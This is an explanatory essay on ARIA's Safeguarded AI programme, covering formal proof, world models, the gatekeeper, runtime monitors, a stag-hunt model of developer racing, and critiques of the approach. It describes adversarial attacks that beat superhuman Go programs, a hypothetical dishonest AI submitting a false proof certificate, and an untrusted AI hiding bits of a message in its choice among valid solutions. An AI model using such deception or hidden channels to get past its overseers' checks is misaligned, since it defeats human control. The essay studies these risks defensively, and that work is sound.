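# ARIA's "Mathematics for Safe AI" and the case for formal methods

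## What ARIA proposed in 2023 and the argument for it

In November 2023, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) opened a research area called Mathematics for Safe AI, on using mathematical proof and explicit models of the world to establish that powerful AI systems will not cause serious harm. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, David "davidad" Dalrymple (2023) argued that testing would not be enough for such systems, that proof might be, and that very few AI researchers were working on it. His argument led to Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme that set out to build a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI system act only where a checked proof showed that the system met its safety requirements. The programme now funds tools for AI-assisted verification, applied first to cybersecurity.

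### How ARIA chooses what to fund

ARIA is a public body that funds risky research. Parliament created it through the *Advanced Research And Invention Agency Act 2022*, after the government announced plans to put £800 million into an independent funder of such research. PoliticsHome's *Thinking allowed* traces the idea to Dominic Cummings, who argued before his time in Downing Street that Britain needed its own version of DARPA, the US defence research agency.

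Under the UK government's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), ARIA rather than ministers sets its research portfolio, and people with technical expertise decide which projects to fund. Programme directors make most of these decisions. They typically serve three years, with a possible two more, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). Each director begins by defining an "opportunity space". ARIA's *How we work* requires this to be an area that is highly important to society, underexplored relative to its potential, and one where new people, ideas or money can make a difference. Within that space, the director builds a programme of coordinated projects, with a budget of £50–80m according to ARIA's *Funding opportunities*. The director can also award "opportunity seeds", grants of up to £500,000 for looser, more speculative work.

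Under these rules, Dalrymple's document had to argue that his field was under-explored, because ARIA does not open a space otherwise. He did not have to show that the idea would work. Ilan Gur, ARIA's founding chief executive, told PoliticsHome that he wanted directors to fear having aimed too low rather than missing their objectives.

Dalrymple is a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter before joining ARIA. He ran Safeguarded AI for almost three years, then handed it to Nora Ammann, who had helped shape it from the start. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists him as technical advisor.

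### Testing and proof

Formal methods are techniques for describing a system mathematically and proving statements about it. Formal verification means proving that the system meets a stated requirement, called its specification. A computer usually checks the proof.

A small program shows how proof differs from testing. Suppose it returns the absolute value of a whole number, and the specification is that the answer must never be negative. A tester tries 5, 0, −3 and a million random numbers, and none of the answers is negative. But a standard 32-bit whole number ranges from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the positive counterpart of the lowest number doesn't fit. Java's built-in absolute value function returns −2,147,483,648 unchanged. One input in about 4.3 billion breaks the specification, and a million random tests have roughly a 1 in 4,300 chance of finding it. Someone who tries to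 prove that the answer is at least zero for every input will find it, because the proof fails for that number. If the programmer makes the program reject that input, the proof succeeds and covers every accepted input without anyone running the program.

A proof applies to a mathematical description of a system and doesn't establish that the description fits the real system. If the prover had treated Java's numbers as ordinary integers, which have no upper limit, the proof would have succeeded the first time and the program would still have been wrong. Establishing that the description fits is much harder for systems that act on the physical world.

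Engineers have used formal methods for decades where mistakes are expensive. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro date the field to the 1980s and note that by 2000 automatic provers routinely checked chip designs. They also cite seL4, the core of an operating system, which was built together with proofs of its properties, though only "with gargantuan effort". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple cites DARPA's HACMS programme as evidence that formally verified software can be meaningfully secure. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. The obstacle to using these methods more widely has been the labour they require, and much of the 2023 proposal rests on the hope that AI can do that work.

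### Two earlier proposals

Dalrymple had sketched a version of the plan in December 2022, in a forum post titled *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He proposed using separate components for work that most AI developers train a single system to do. Some components would learn a model of the world from scientific data and find out from people what they want, others would use that model to plan, and others would act in real time. Because the model would be separate, people could read it and an algorithm could check plans against it.

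Dalrymple's post rests on several hypotheses, which he stated openly. People must be able to understand a sufficiently detailed world model about as well as they understand existing science. They must also be able to use that model to describe features of possible futures that are enough to rule out existential catastrophe with high probability. A verified algorithm must be able to set firm bounds on a trained system's performance, with AI able to speed up the check but not to affect whether its answer is correct. Dalrymple expected that if one of these hypotheses failed, people would notice before deployment, and the plan would end as "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is optimistic, since the Java example shows how a wrong model can pass its check.

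According to an answer beneath the post, researchers have many theories of why a capable system might misbehave in new situations, and checking the system against a specification is appealing because it would catch the misbehaviour whatever the cause. The answer describes ordinary debugging, by contrast, as "whack-a-mole". In March 2024 davidad marked the post as largely outdated and referred readers to the Safeguarded AI programme thesis.

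Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, published their paper in September 2023. Its central point is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. Checking a proof also takes little computation, even when finding it was very hard. So people could require an AI they do not trust to supply a proof with each program it writes or action it recommends, and then check the proof. People, with AI help, would keep control of the specification, while machines would find the algorithm, write the code and prove that the code meets the specification.

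Tegmark and Omohundro go further than Dalrymple. They want graphics processors, drones, DNA synthesis machines and other hardware to run only programs that have such a proof, and in their paper's subtitle they call the approach "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Dalrymple listed the paper among his sources but wrote only that world models and proofs "may be the answer".

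### The argument of November 2023

The first version of the document, *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need*, asked readers for feedback and promised seed money for researchers unlikely to find it elsewhere. The title later changed, but the argument stayed the same. Dalrymple set it out as three beliefs, each with a premise leading to a conclusion.

| Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Future AI will be powerful enough to transform or threaten civilisation on a global scale. | People need new technologies to certify that AI systems acting on the physical world bring the intended benefits and avoid harm. |
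| AI may anticipate and exploit states of the world beyond human experience or comprehension, so testing will not be reliable enough for certification. | Mathematical proof is a critical and underexplored basis for verifying AI. |
| It will eventually be possible to build rigorous models, open to human audit, of the physical and social conditions on which human flourishing depends. | Researchers should start building such world models now. |

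Dalrymple supported the claim about power mostly with testimony. He cited AI researchers and company heads who had acknowledged a risk of human extinction, and OpenAI's admission in 2023 that it had no way to control a potentially superintelligent AI. This is good evidence that informed people were worried, but it is not by itself an argument for certification. Someone equally worried might prefer not to build such systems, or to build them and watch them closely.

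The argument depends more on the claim about testing, and Dalrymple overstated part of it. He wrote that benchmarks rest on statistical assumptions that are sound only in the limit of infinitely large test sets, but finite tests can also support guarantees. After 3,000 independent runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, provided that later cases come from the same source as the tests. That condition is the weak point, because an adversary deliberately looks for unusual cases and a capable AI system may steer into situations that no tester thought to include. A larger test set does not help much if it still leaves out those situations.

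Even then, proof is not the only option, because monitoring a system in use or studying its internal workings might also make up for some of what testing misses. And a proof that an AI-controlled power grid will stay stable needs a mathematical description of the grid, so the case for proof outside pure software depends on the belief about world models. Dalrymple gave no date for "eventually". As signs of progress, he cited AI work on cancer and fusion energy, including research with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold shows that AI can speed up scientific modelling, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can help build models people can audit, since it is itself a large neural network.

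Dalrymple also conceded that formally verifying fully general AI "may be impossible", but wrote that people can probably use such AI to develop precise problem specifications and then solutions that they can certify. The controller for the grid would then need a proof, but the AI that designed it would not.

Proving things about a narrower product avoids part of an older objection. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could prove in advance that a real general AI would keep to its original goal. He suspected that the only designs that allowed such a proof would need infeasible amounts of computation. Goertzel also warned that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. A proof about a power grid carries the same kind of risk, because its model of the grid may be wrong.

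### What the Go examples support

The case against testing rests on two pictures of Go boards. One shows "move 37", which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the former world champion Lee Se-dol in 2016 and which shocked professional players with its inventiveness. The move supports the idea that AI can find good options outside human experience, but it does not show that testing fails, because people learned how strong AlphaGo was by playing against it.

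The other picture is better evidence. It shows Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, using a trick that an AI had discovered to beat a Go program that experts rated above AlphaGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attacking programs against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Their first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game early. The researchers blocked that with a hand-written rule and trained again, and the new attacker exploited KataGo's failure to detect when a ring-shaped group of its own stones is about to be captured.

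This "cyclic" attack won more than 97% of games when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The attacker loses to amateurs, so it was beating KataGo by exploiting a flaw, not by being the better player. Human experts can learn the attack, and it also works on other superhuman Go programs.

Later work makes the point harder to dismiss as a bug awaiting a patch. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

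- KataGo's developers had added examples of the cyclic attack to its training. The original attacker then stopped winning, but with further training it got back to 92%, for 8% of the computing cost of the defence.
- The researchers ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other. A fresh attacker then beat the final defender in 81% of games, using under 5% of the defender's computing power.
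- They built a Go program on a different type of neural network. Cyclic attacks beat that as well.

These results are strong evidence that excellent average performance can hide repeatable failures that are easy to trigger, even in a game with exact rules and few legal moves per turn. They are weaker evidence that formal proof is needed, because adversarial search, a demanding kind of testing, exposed the failures, and none of the three defences used formal verification. Go is also the easy case for Dalrymple's plan, since its rules are already a perfect world model. If nobody can yet prove that a strong Go program is free of such blunders, a similar proof for the power grid will be harder to produce.

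### Was the field neglected?

Dalrymple reported that under 0.4% of papers at top AI conferences mentioned keywords related to mathematical proof or similar formal methods. A chart beside the claim showed about 3 papers on formal methods in AI in 2018 and 30 in 2023, while the whole field grew from under 300 papers a year in 2008 to "over 5000".

The figures are slightly inconsistent. Thirty papers out of 5,000 is 0.6%, and the share would be below 0.4% only if the total was above 7,500, or if the percentage covers other years or a different set of papers. Counting papers at AI conferences also leaves out work published elsewhere, and some of Dalrymple's own references come from control-engineering journals. These problems don't change the order of magnitude, and the share was tiny, though a tenfold rise in five years is fast.

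A low count could mean that researchers overlooked a promising field, or that they considered it and decided, as Goertzel did, that it would not work. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) suggested a third explanation in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and placed only two under "safety by design", a category that includes formal guarantees and other alternatives to today's methods. They argued that the companies had little commercial reason to do more, because such work would not make current products more useful and, as a long-term bet, attracts less public attention. This favours Dalrymple's reading, since a public funder can pay for work that companies have little incentive to do. However, some of the paper's reviewers called guaranteed-safe AI a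 particularly ambitious topic.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate areas of AI safety and security research, and the specialists rated practical evaluation and monitoring above theoretical work. This is weak evidence about tractability because several of the top areas had only three or four ratings. The question was also whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress, which slow foundational research tends not to show in that time.

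By 2026 the neglect claim needs to distinguish proof in general from proof used for safety. AI companies were already working on proof. Tegmark and Omohundro note that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in one standard collection in 2020, and that a Meta system reached 82.6% in 2022. But the companies had mostly not used proof for safety. Work on AI-assisted proof has since grown quickly. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. The start-up Harmonic builds AI that proves its answers in Lean, and the philanthropic AI for Math Fund has paid for tools in this area since December 2024.

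Finding proofs is no longer a neglected problem, and Dalrymple changed course in response. In November 2025 he told ARIA that a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning side now seemed much less valuable than it had at the start, because he expected many of the abilities he needed to arrive "by default".

Deciding what to prove may still be an obstacle. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, argues that AI agents write software much faster than anyone can verify it. It also argues that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to audit. When ARIA moved Mathematics for Safe AI into a broader opportunity space in August 2026, it said the original beliefs and observations "still hold" but gave no new paper count. The best available figures for the modelling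 and specification work come from Delaney and colleagues and stop in July 2024.

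## How the gatekeeper was meant to work

Dalrymple set out the design in the first programme thesis for Safeguarded AI, which explained what the programme would try to show. ARIA published the thesis in February 2024 and revised it later that year. The aim was to get useful work out of powerful AI without having to trust it. In TNW's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024), Dalrymple described today's most capable models as "an engine to drive at speed, but along rails of mathematical reasoning".

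ARIA split the work into scaffolding (TA1), machine learning (TA2) and applications (TA3). The scaffolding covered the modelling language and the proof checker. One suggested application was an AI system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid.

### The world model and the specification

The first step is to write a world model, an explicit mathematical description of the part of the world the AI will affect. For the grid, that would include power stations, lines, demand and weather.

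ARIA planned to copy a leading AI model several times and train each copy for a different job. One copy would talk to engineers, another would read scientific papers, and others would work from measurements. Each would propose changes to the world model, as programmers do with shared code, and people would review every change.

ARIA wanted to limit these copies to roughly human ability so that the reviewers could follow the copies' proposals, because no program can check that a model of the grid is true. The AI that later searches for proofs could be far more capable, since a small program can check its proofs.

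The model does not have to predict exactly what will happen. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees, which can be correct even if nobody knows the exact temperature. A model that includes everything that could really happen, and perhaps some things that couldn't, is a "sound over-approximation", and a proof that covers every case in such a model also covers the real system.

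Long records might show how often an electrical transformer fails, but nobody can give a reliable probability that a neighbouring country will cut its electricity exports. Uncertainty without reliable probabilities is called Knightian, and ARIA's approach to it was to require a proof that holds for every possibility in a set. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests treating human behaviour the same way, because a model that predicted people accurately would itself amount to artificial general intelligence.

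The next step is to agree on a specification. People with a stake in the grid discuss which risks they would accept, and another copy of the AI turns their answers into precise statements. ARIA's example requires the probability that an AI controller harms someone to be below 1 in 10,000. The verifier checks this by comparing two runs of the world model under the same circumstances, one with the AI in charge and one in which the controller does nothing. A harm counts only if the person would have escaped it in the second run.

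If the specification compares the AI with a grid that has no working controller, an AI that harmed almost everyone might still meet it, because such a grid might collapse and harm the same people. Engineers would do better to compare the AI with the grid's existing controller.

### The controller and its proof

AI then trains the controller. The process resembles ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, but it also aims for a neural network that is easy to prove things about. If the verifier finds conditions under which the controller breaks the specification, those conditions go into the training data. The verifier can also block unsafe actions during training.

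Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification. The proof has to show that the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below the agreed limit for each of infinitely many plausible starting conditions. The AI submits a proof certificate, which a small program checks. If the certificate passes, the operator may deploy the controller. If it fails, the AI gets an error message or a counterexample and tries again.

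As Tegmark and Omohundro had argued, people can check a proof without trusting the AI that found it. Suppose someone claims that 8,633 is not prime and offers 89 × 97 as evidence. Anyone can do the multiplication, and it doesn't matter who found the two factors or why. A proof certificate lets people check harder claims in the same way.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker can be a few hundred lines of code, so people need to understand the checker but not the proof or the controller. ARIA wanted a formal proof that the checker itself was correct.

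People would still have to trust the world model, the specification and the software that turns the verified network into a running program. ARIA listed high assurance for that software only as a "stretch goal".

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a whole number describes the stress on a grid. It starts at 0, may go negative, and is unsafe at 5. In the world model, with the AI controller in charge, stress rises by 1 with probability 1/4 and falls by 1 with probability 3/4. The specification requires the chance of ever reaching 5 to be below 0.5%.

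No simulation can run forever, so the AI looks for a function that settles the question. It proposes V(k) = 3^(k−5), where k is the stress level. A step up multiplies V by 3 and a step down divides it by 3. The checker confirms three facts:

- V is never negative.
- V equals 1 at level 5.
- V stays the same on average after each step, because 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1.

The average value of V therefore stays at its starting value, V(0) = 1/243. If q is the chance of ever reaching level 5, and each run stops when it gets there, those runs contribute q × 1 to the average. The other runs contribute at least zero, so q is at most 1/243, or about 0.4%, and the controller passes.

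A dishonest AI might offer V(k) = 10^(k−5) instead, which would put the risk at 1 in 100,000. The checker calculates 1/4 × 10 + 3/4 × 1/10 = 2.575, which is more than 1, and rejects the certificate. Control engineers call functions like V barrier certificates, and ARIA listed them among the types of proof its language should accept. Finding one for a real grid with thousands of variables would be much harder.

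If the real probability of a rise is 0.4, the chance of reaching level 5 is (2/3)^5, or about 13%, which is 32 times higher. The error comes from the model, since every step of the proof was valid.

The engineers can fix this by assuming only that the probability lies between 0.25 and 0.4. The AI then needs a function that does not rise on average for any value in that range, and (3/2)^(k−5) works. It guarantees that the risk is at most 13%, even if the probability keeps changing within the range. If the engineers had instead treated 0.25 and 0.4 as equally likely, they would have calculated a risk of about 7%, which is too low if the real value is 0.4.

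The guarantee based on the full range is far above the 0.5% limit, so the checker would now reject the controller. The operator would need a better controller, or enough data to narrow the range. The guarantee still holds only if the real probability is within the range. If that probability is 0.5, the grid is certain to reach level 5 eventually.

### The monitor and the backup

Because models can be wrong, the design includes a runtime monitor. After deployment, it compares data from the grid with the assumptions behind the proof. If the data don't fit the assumptions, a backup controller takes over. It performs less well but keeps the grid safe in a wider range of conditions. The design needs a backup because simply switching the AI off would not be safe for a grid, or for a car on a motorway.

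In the example, the monitor could call in the backup when stress reaches 3. If the model is right, this happens in only 1 run in 27, so reaching 3 is a sign that something may be wrong. If the real probability of a rise is 0.4, it happens in 8 runs in 27. Suppose the backup cuts power to some customers, which reduces the probability of a rise to 0.1. The chance of going from 3 to 5 is then 1/81, and the overall chance of reaching 5 is 8/27 × 1/81, or about 0.4%, which is back below the original limit. However, when the model is right, the backup cuts power unnecessarily in 1 run in 27. Someone also still has to establish that the backup reduces the probability to 0.1.

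ARIA also drew on *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021). CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software acts on physical processes. In the usual version of this architecture, an unverified advanced controller runs the system, and a backup that engineers have proved safe can take over. This design replaces the proof about the backup with checks during operation. Before each action, the system checks that the backup could still recover afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, and it can recover because it passed the check one step earlier. In one case study, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

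This makes verification easier, because the system has to look only a short way ahead. But each check still uses a model to predict what the next action will do, so the check cannot replace a monitor that tests the model against data.

Short periods also limit the damage from a faulty model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1−ε)^n if the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε. With an error chance of 0.1% per step, that minimum is 99% over 10 steps but only 37% over 1,000. They suggest that operators could deploy a system for a fixed time and then require it to pass verification again.

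### The wider framework

The gatekeeper is one version of what the same paper calls "guaranteed safe AI". The 17 authors include the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Tegmark and Omohundro. The paper defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. The verifier may supply either a formal proof or an estimate that approaches the right answer as computing time increases, so a system can count as guaranteed safe without a proof.

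The paper grades approaches to each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked, which is separate from how feasible they are. The scale for world models has six levels:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings people cannot inspect |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, which people test against models from science |
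| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

The verification scale runs from no guarantee to a proof that a person can read:

| Level | Verification |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests, from improvised ones to standard sets and partly randomised ones |
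| 4–5 | Automated search for inputs that cause failures; level 5 also uses the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | Methods that would cover every possible input if they ran forever; level 7 looks first where failure seems likeliest |
| 8 | As level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

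The grid proof in the example is at level 10, and experts could have audited its model to level 3. Neither the proof nor the audit would have prevented the error if the experts had also believed that the probability of a rise was 1/4.

A third scale ranks specifications in eight levels, from no specification, through hand-written rules for limited properties, to a complete account of everything people might want. The difficulty of writing a specification depends heavily on the application. To translate a program from one language to another, engineers mainly need to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. The paper's most ambitious example, an AI that stabilises the climate, would need a model of how the climate responds to different interventions and a definition of a healthy ecosystem.

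In its revised thesis, ARIA aimed for world models at levels 2 to 4 and safety guarantees at levels 7 to 9. This meant ARIA was now prepared to fund some methods below level 8, the minimum that Dalrymple and colleagues set for strong guarantees. It explained that nobody knew whether powerful AI could produce the certificates ARIA wanted.

### Why rivals might cooperate

ARIA also hoped to discourage AI developers from racing each other. A developer that fears an AI accident may still race ahead if it expects its rivals to do so. ARIA argued that cooperation could become a stable choice if guaranteed systems met two conditions. Within 15 years, they would have to defend humanity against rogue AI well enough to end the period of acute risk. Until then, they would have to yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. ARIA hoped to build a scientific consensus that this path was feasible,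 but it has since dropped that goal.

An appendix to the thesis models the choice as a game between two developers. Each chooses either safe AI, with quantitative guarantees, or unconstrained AI. An accident is worth 0 to both, and winning the race with unconstrained AI and no accident is worth 1. ARIA made these assumptions:

- Unconstrained AI has a 50% chance of causing an accident, and safe AI has a 0.6% chance.
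- A safe developer has a 5% chance of beating an unconstrained rival.
- A developer that loses to unconstrained AI keeps 10% of the winner's value. One that loses to safe AI keeps at least 99%, because safe developers would share the benefits.
- Developers discount future value by 5.33% a year, the US interest rate at the time.

For a successful programme, ARIA assumed that the period of acute risk would last 10 years and that safe AI would yield 16.9% of unconstrained AI's value during it. Developers could then use AI freely, so the safe path would keep about 66% of the total long-run value. The expected payoffs to one developer are:

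| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer chooses safe** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Developer chooses unconstrained** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both developers choose safe AI, either one would lower its payoff from 0.66 to 0.51 by switching to racing. But if both race, either one would lower its payoff from 0.28 to 0.08 by switching to safe AI alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Cooperation is best for both developers, but with these payoffs, each should cooperate only if it thinks the other is more than about 57% likely to do the same.

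Proof certificates might give rivals some of that confidence, because they could check each other's certificates without trusting each other. ARIA mentioned zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a statement is true without revealing the details behind it. But a certificate for one system would not rule out the possibility that a rival had an uncertified system elsewhere.

ARIA's two conditions are slightly too loose for its own model. According to its formulas, cooperation is stable only if the safe path keeps at least about 51% of the long-run value. If safe AI yields 5% in the meantime, the period of acute risk can last up to about 14 years. If it lasts 15, the yield has to be nearly 9%. Shortening the period matters much more than raising the yield, since cooperation is stable at 13 years even if safe AI earns nothing during that time. ARIA put the prevailing view at about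 30 years and 3%, and with those figures both developers would do better racing than cooperating.

The result also depends heavily on the 50% chance of an accident. ARIA called this figure "minimally confident", meaning that it assumes as little as possible, but elsewhere in the thesis ARIA handles this kind of uncertainty by considering a range of possibilities. In its 10-year case, cooperation stops being stable if developers put the chance of an accident below about 34%. A developer that puts it at 10% would expect 0.89 from racing against a safe rival and only 0.66 from cooperating. If developers are more patient, with a discount rate of 1% a year, which ARIA also considered, the threshold falls to about 9%.

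Sharing matters just as much. If the loser of a race between two safe developers got 10% as much value as the winner instead of 99%, cooperation would be worth about 0.36 to each, but either could get about 0.48 by switching to unconstrained AI.

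## Whether it can be done: the doubts and the replies

Most critics of the gatekeeper accept that a small program can check a proof. They doubt that people can supply the world model and specification the proof depends on, or that anyone can find proofs for systems large enough to matter.

### Can a world model be accurate enough?

Nora Ammann, who now runs the programme, answered the main objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One of the two critiques she found most substantive came from Andrew Dickson, who argued in 2024 that proofs can cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example was the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out bugs in its onboard software, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself, which a short circuit or a faulty transistor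 could still have ruined.

Ammann replied that a model has to include everything that could happen but doesn't have to predict what will. In an invented example, a warehouse robot moves at 1 metre per second and takes one second and half a metre to stop. Nobody can predict where a worker will walk, so the model includes workers moving in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. A worker can cover at most 2 metres while the robot is stopping, so if the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 2.5 metres, it will never hit anyone while moving.

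That proof doesn't require a model of human psychology, but it assumes that the sensors detect everyone and that the limit on walking speed is correct. If workers sometimes run at 6 metres per second, the safe distance grows to 6.5 metres, and a robot in a busy warehouse would hardly move.

The method does not work for chatbots. People can react to a message in almost any way, so a model that allows for every reaction will always include some that lead to harm, and no message passes. Ammann accepts this. She thinks the approach suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not chatbots.

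DNA synthesis is a harder case. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted synthesis machines to run only with a proof of safety. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proofs would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Ammann replied that researchers could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating a whole human body. They could check each protein of the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells, modelling only a tiny patch of membrane, to see whether any pair lets the virus in.

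This would simplify the problem a great deal, but it covers only one danger, since a DNA sequence can also code for a toxin. Ammann concedes that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities and that the check would flag some useful gene therapies. In a comment beneath her post, Omohundro said that he and Tegmark had meant something simpler, in which a biosafety board would list the safe sequences and the machine would refuse all others. Engineers might well manage that, but the proof would show only that the machine obeys the list, and whether the listed sequences are safe would depend on the board's judgement.

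Hatfield-Dodds made a more general objection in the talk: a world model does not solve the safety problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather engineers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Replying to Ammann, he called the approach "vaporware" and added that a real guarantee would make it pointless to monitor a system in use. That last point overlooks that the monitor is there in case the model is wrong, though his objection to the word "guaranteed" is fair.

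Dickson also accused advocates of promising a failure rate of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé, now ARIA's science and technology lead for the programme, answered that a specification may allow some probability of harm. The accusation fits Tegmark and Omohundro better than it fits Dalrymple.

Dalrymple and colleagues have another answer to the worry that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need to predict the world well, so accurate enough models must be possible. This does not follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while the gatekeeper needs a model that covers every way things could go wrong. The AI's knowledge might also be stored in a neural network that nobody can audit, and they accept in the same paper that people may have to trade readability against accuracy. They are more convincing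 when they argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

There is little evidence from working systems. Ammann cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the bat's soft rubber. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But she notes that nobody had certified a limit on the simulation's error, which the gatekeeper would need.

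*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to research in which AI systems learned world models with a measurable error. This could supply the missing bound, but the measurements support it only for conditions similar to those in which they were taken. Yu's survey, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), adds that accurate prediction alone does not make a world model safe to use, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

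The original plan needed a model of far more than a warehouse. Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reported in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023) that Dalrymple expected the world model to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. They could not say how much of the biosphere and human civilisation it would have to include. They also worried that experts would struggle to audit it, because its treatment of Knightian uncertainty drew on a theory that only three people fully understood, according to one of the theory's developers. A reviewer who commented on their post found the cost estimate very implausible and doubted that the plan could deliver even a provably safe robot factory.

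ARIA's aims are now more modest. Its thesis of May 2026 suggests that the programme may have to verify the consistency of scientific models in fields such as ecology and macroeconomics instead of their correctness, though a consistent model can still be wrong.

Settling this would probably take a long trial rather than more argument. Someone would have to publish a model's bounds in advance, run a real system for years and count how often events fell outside them. The bounds would also have to be tight enough for the system to be useful. In a review of the 2023 post about two years later, one of its authors wrote that the main obstacle to recommending such plans to policymakers was the lack of prototypes. Even the demonstration in a simple video game that the post had proposed did not yet exist.

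### Can anyone specify harm?

Even with a perfect model of the grid, engineers would have to decide which outcomes to forbid. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague, and that a measurable substitute may stop tracking real harm once an AI optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

Dalrymple's answer is to specify cautious limits instead of all human values. In an example that Kolly and Segerie report, keeping sound below 80 decibels is enough to protect people's hearing, so nobody has to understand music to do it. This works because hearing damage depends largely on the sound level, which a meter can measure.

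For harm more generally, he hoped to draw formal boundaries around people and other things worth protecting, and forbid the AI to cross them. Violence and pandemics cross the boundary of the body, while cancer develops inside it, so the specification would rule out violence and pandemics without requiring the AI to cure cancer. But awkward cases are easy to find, since a vaccination also crosses the boundary, and a lie reaches a person in the same way as honest advice.

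A limit does have an advantage over a reward, because a system can satisfy it completely. A system rewarded for reducing noise can always gain by reducing it further, but one required to stay below 80 decibels has met the requirement once it does. Dalrymple and colleagues insist that specifications be fully satisfiable in this way because it removes some of the pressure to exploit flaws in the definition. Some pressure will remain, since a controller trained to cut costs within a safety limit will tend to operate close to that limit, where a flaw in the definition matters most.

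Software is a good place to test whether people can write down what they mean, because it hardly involves the physical world. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program might keep one 2 or drop both. To express the second meaning, Lahiri requires that every item in the output occurs exactly once in the input, and that every item occurring exactly once in the input is in the output. But the output 1, 1, 3, 4 also meets both conditions, so a program proved to satisfy them could still return duplicates.

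Expert reviewers miss such gaps too. They gave a "strong" rating to a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required everything in the output to be in both lists, but did not require the output to include every shared element, so a program that always returned an empty list would have passed.

An automated check found the mistake. It takes examples of correct behaviour, which the specification should accept, and alters their outputs to see whether the specification rejects them. Lahiri reports that it found, in all, three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human labelling had missed. The check is useful, but it is a form of testing, so even when a proof covers every input, people's confidence that they have proved the right thing still comes partly from examples. This weakens Dalrymple's contrast between testing and proof.

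AI can help people choose the examples. A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and has the user pick the right output. In a study of 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. They still misjudged about one in six programs, even though the benchmark problems were small.

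An untrusted AI can choose anything that a specification leaves open. If 1,024 different solutions would pass, its choice among them can carry 10 bits of hidden information, and larger sets could carry whole messages. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI could then only supply it or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This suits problems with a single right answer. Tiny changes to a neural network's weights usually make no practical difference, so engineers would have to use her weaker option there and limit how much information the choice can carry.

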